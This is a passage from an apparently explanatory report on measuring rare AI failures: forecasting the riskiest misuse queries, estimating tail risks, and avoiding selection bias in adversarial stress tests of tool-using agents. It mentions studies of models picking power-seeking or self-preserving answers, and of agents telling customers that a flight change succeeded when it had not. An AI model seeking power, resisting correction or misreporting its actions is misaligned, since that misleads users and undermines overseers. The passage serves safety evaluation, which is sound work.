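where $p$ is the value that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten riskiest queries in the sample. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 succeeds 0.1 percent of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds 1 percent of the time. The factor is then two thirds, and the method predicts about 4.6 percent for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13 percent for the riskiest in 100,000.

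Jones and colleagues mainly tested their forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3 and 3.5 models that newer ones have since replaced. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average and the 72 percent figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be that bad.

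Some forecasts were much more accurate. When Jones and colleagues measured success by sampling full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was about 1.5-fold. They also forecast whether different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and their forecasts of the highest probability were off by about 15 percent on average. Answers to those questions may be weak evidence of what a model would do in a real task.

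AST's prompts can't simply replace the random sample in this method. The extrapolation depends on knowing that a query was the riskiest of, say, 1,000 random ones, and a prompt optimised by a search has no such rank. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find behaviour too rare to come up in practice. Their method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. In the misuse tests, another Claude model wrote the queries, so the accuracy of the forecasts there doesn't show that they would hold for real users.

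Newer methods estimate how often a model fails on a particular prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, drawing samples from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. This method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second model by devoting more of the sampling to partly written responses that seem to be heading towards a failure. Testers could use either method to estimate how often the model fails on each prompt that AST finds, but they would still not know how often people send those prompts.

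### Repeating agent tests on fresh tasks

A search can also overestimate how often a prompt causes failures, because language models may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose 1,000 prompts each cause a failure 20 percent of the time, and a tester tries each one five times. By chance, about seven will fail at least four times. A search that keeps the worst prompts will return those seven with measured failure rates of at least 80 percent, but on new tries they will fail only about 20 percent of the time.

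Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of error, without using AST, in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*. They tested agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They compared a basic agent with one that makes a plan and checks its work, and with another that asks for approval before irreversible actions. They used 40 tasks to choose the best version and find the types of task on which its advantage shrank, then tested those choices, unchanged, on 40 new tasks.

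With the model Qwen3-8B, the planning agent succeeded 3.75 percentage points more often than the basic agent on the first 40 tasks. This was a difference of only three successes in 80 runs, two per task, and it disappeared on the new tasks. Using a second model led to a different choice of agent and different supposed weak spots. The new tasks confirmed none of the ten claims that Xu and colleagues had planned to test for each model.

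The differences may still be real, because forty tasks are too few to detect a modest effect and the models failed many tasks whichever version of the agent they used. When Xu and colleagues planted a known weakness in artificial data with 200 tasks, their procedure found and confirmed it 65 percent of the time. AST studies of agents could split their tasks the same way, searching on one set and reporting failure rates only from another.

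A failure that recurs may still not be the agent's fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fed agents false information through their tools, for example by reporting that a flight change had succeeded when it hadn't. In 44 of its 1,191 tests of this kind, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it at some point. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those 44 tests. In the other 27, the agent had already used it, perhaps by telling the customer that the flight had changed.

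The agent in those 27 runs might have done better to check first, but it wasn't ignoring any evidence it had when it first used the information. Engineers would need to make one agent check that a change went through before reporting it, and make the other act on a contradiction it has already seen. An AST reward that counts only the final error would give both failures the same score.
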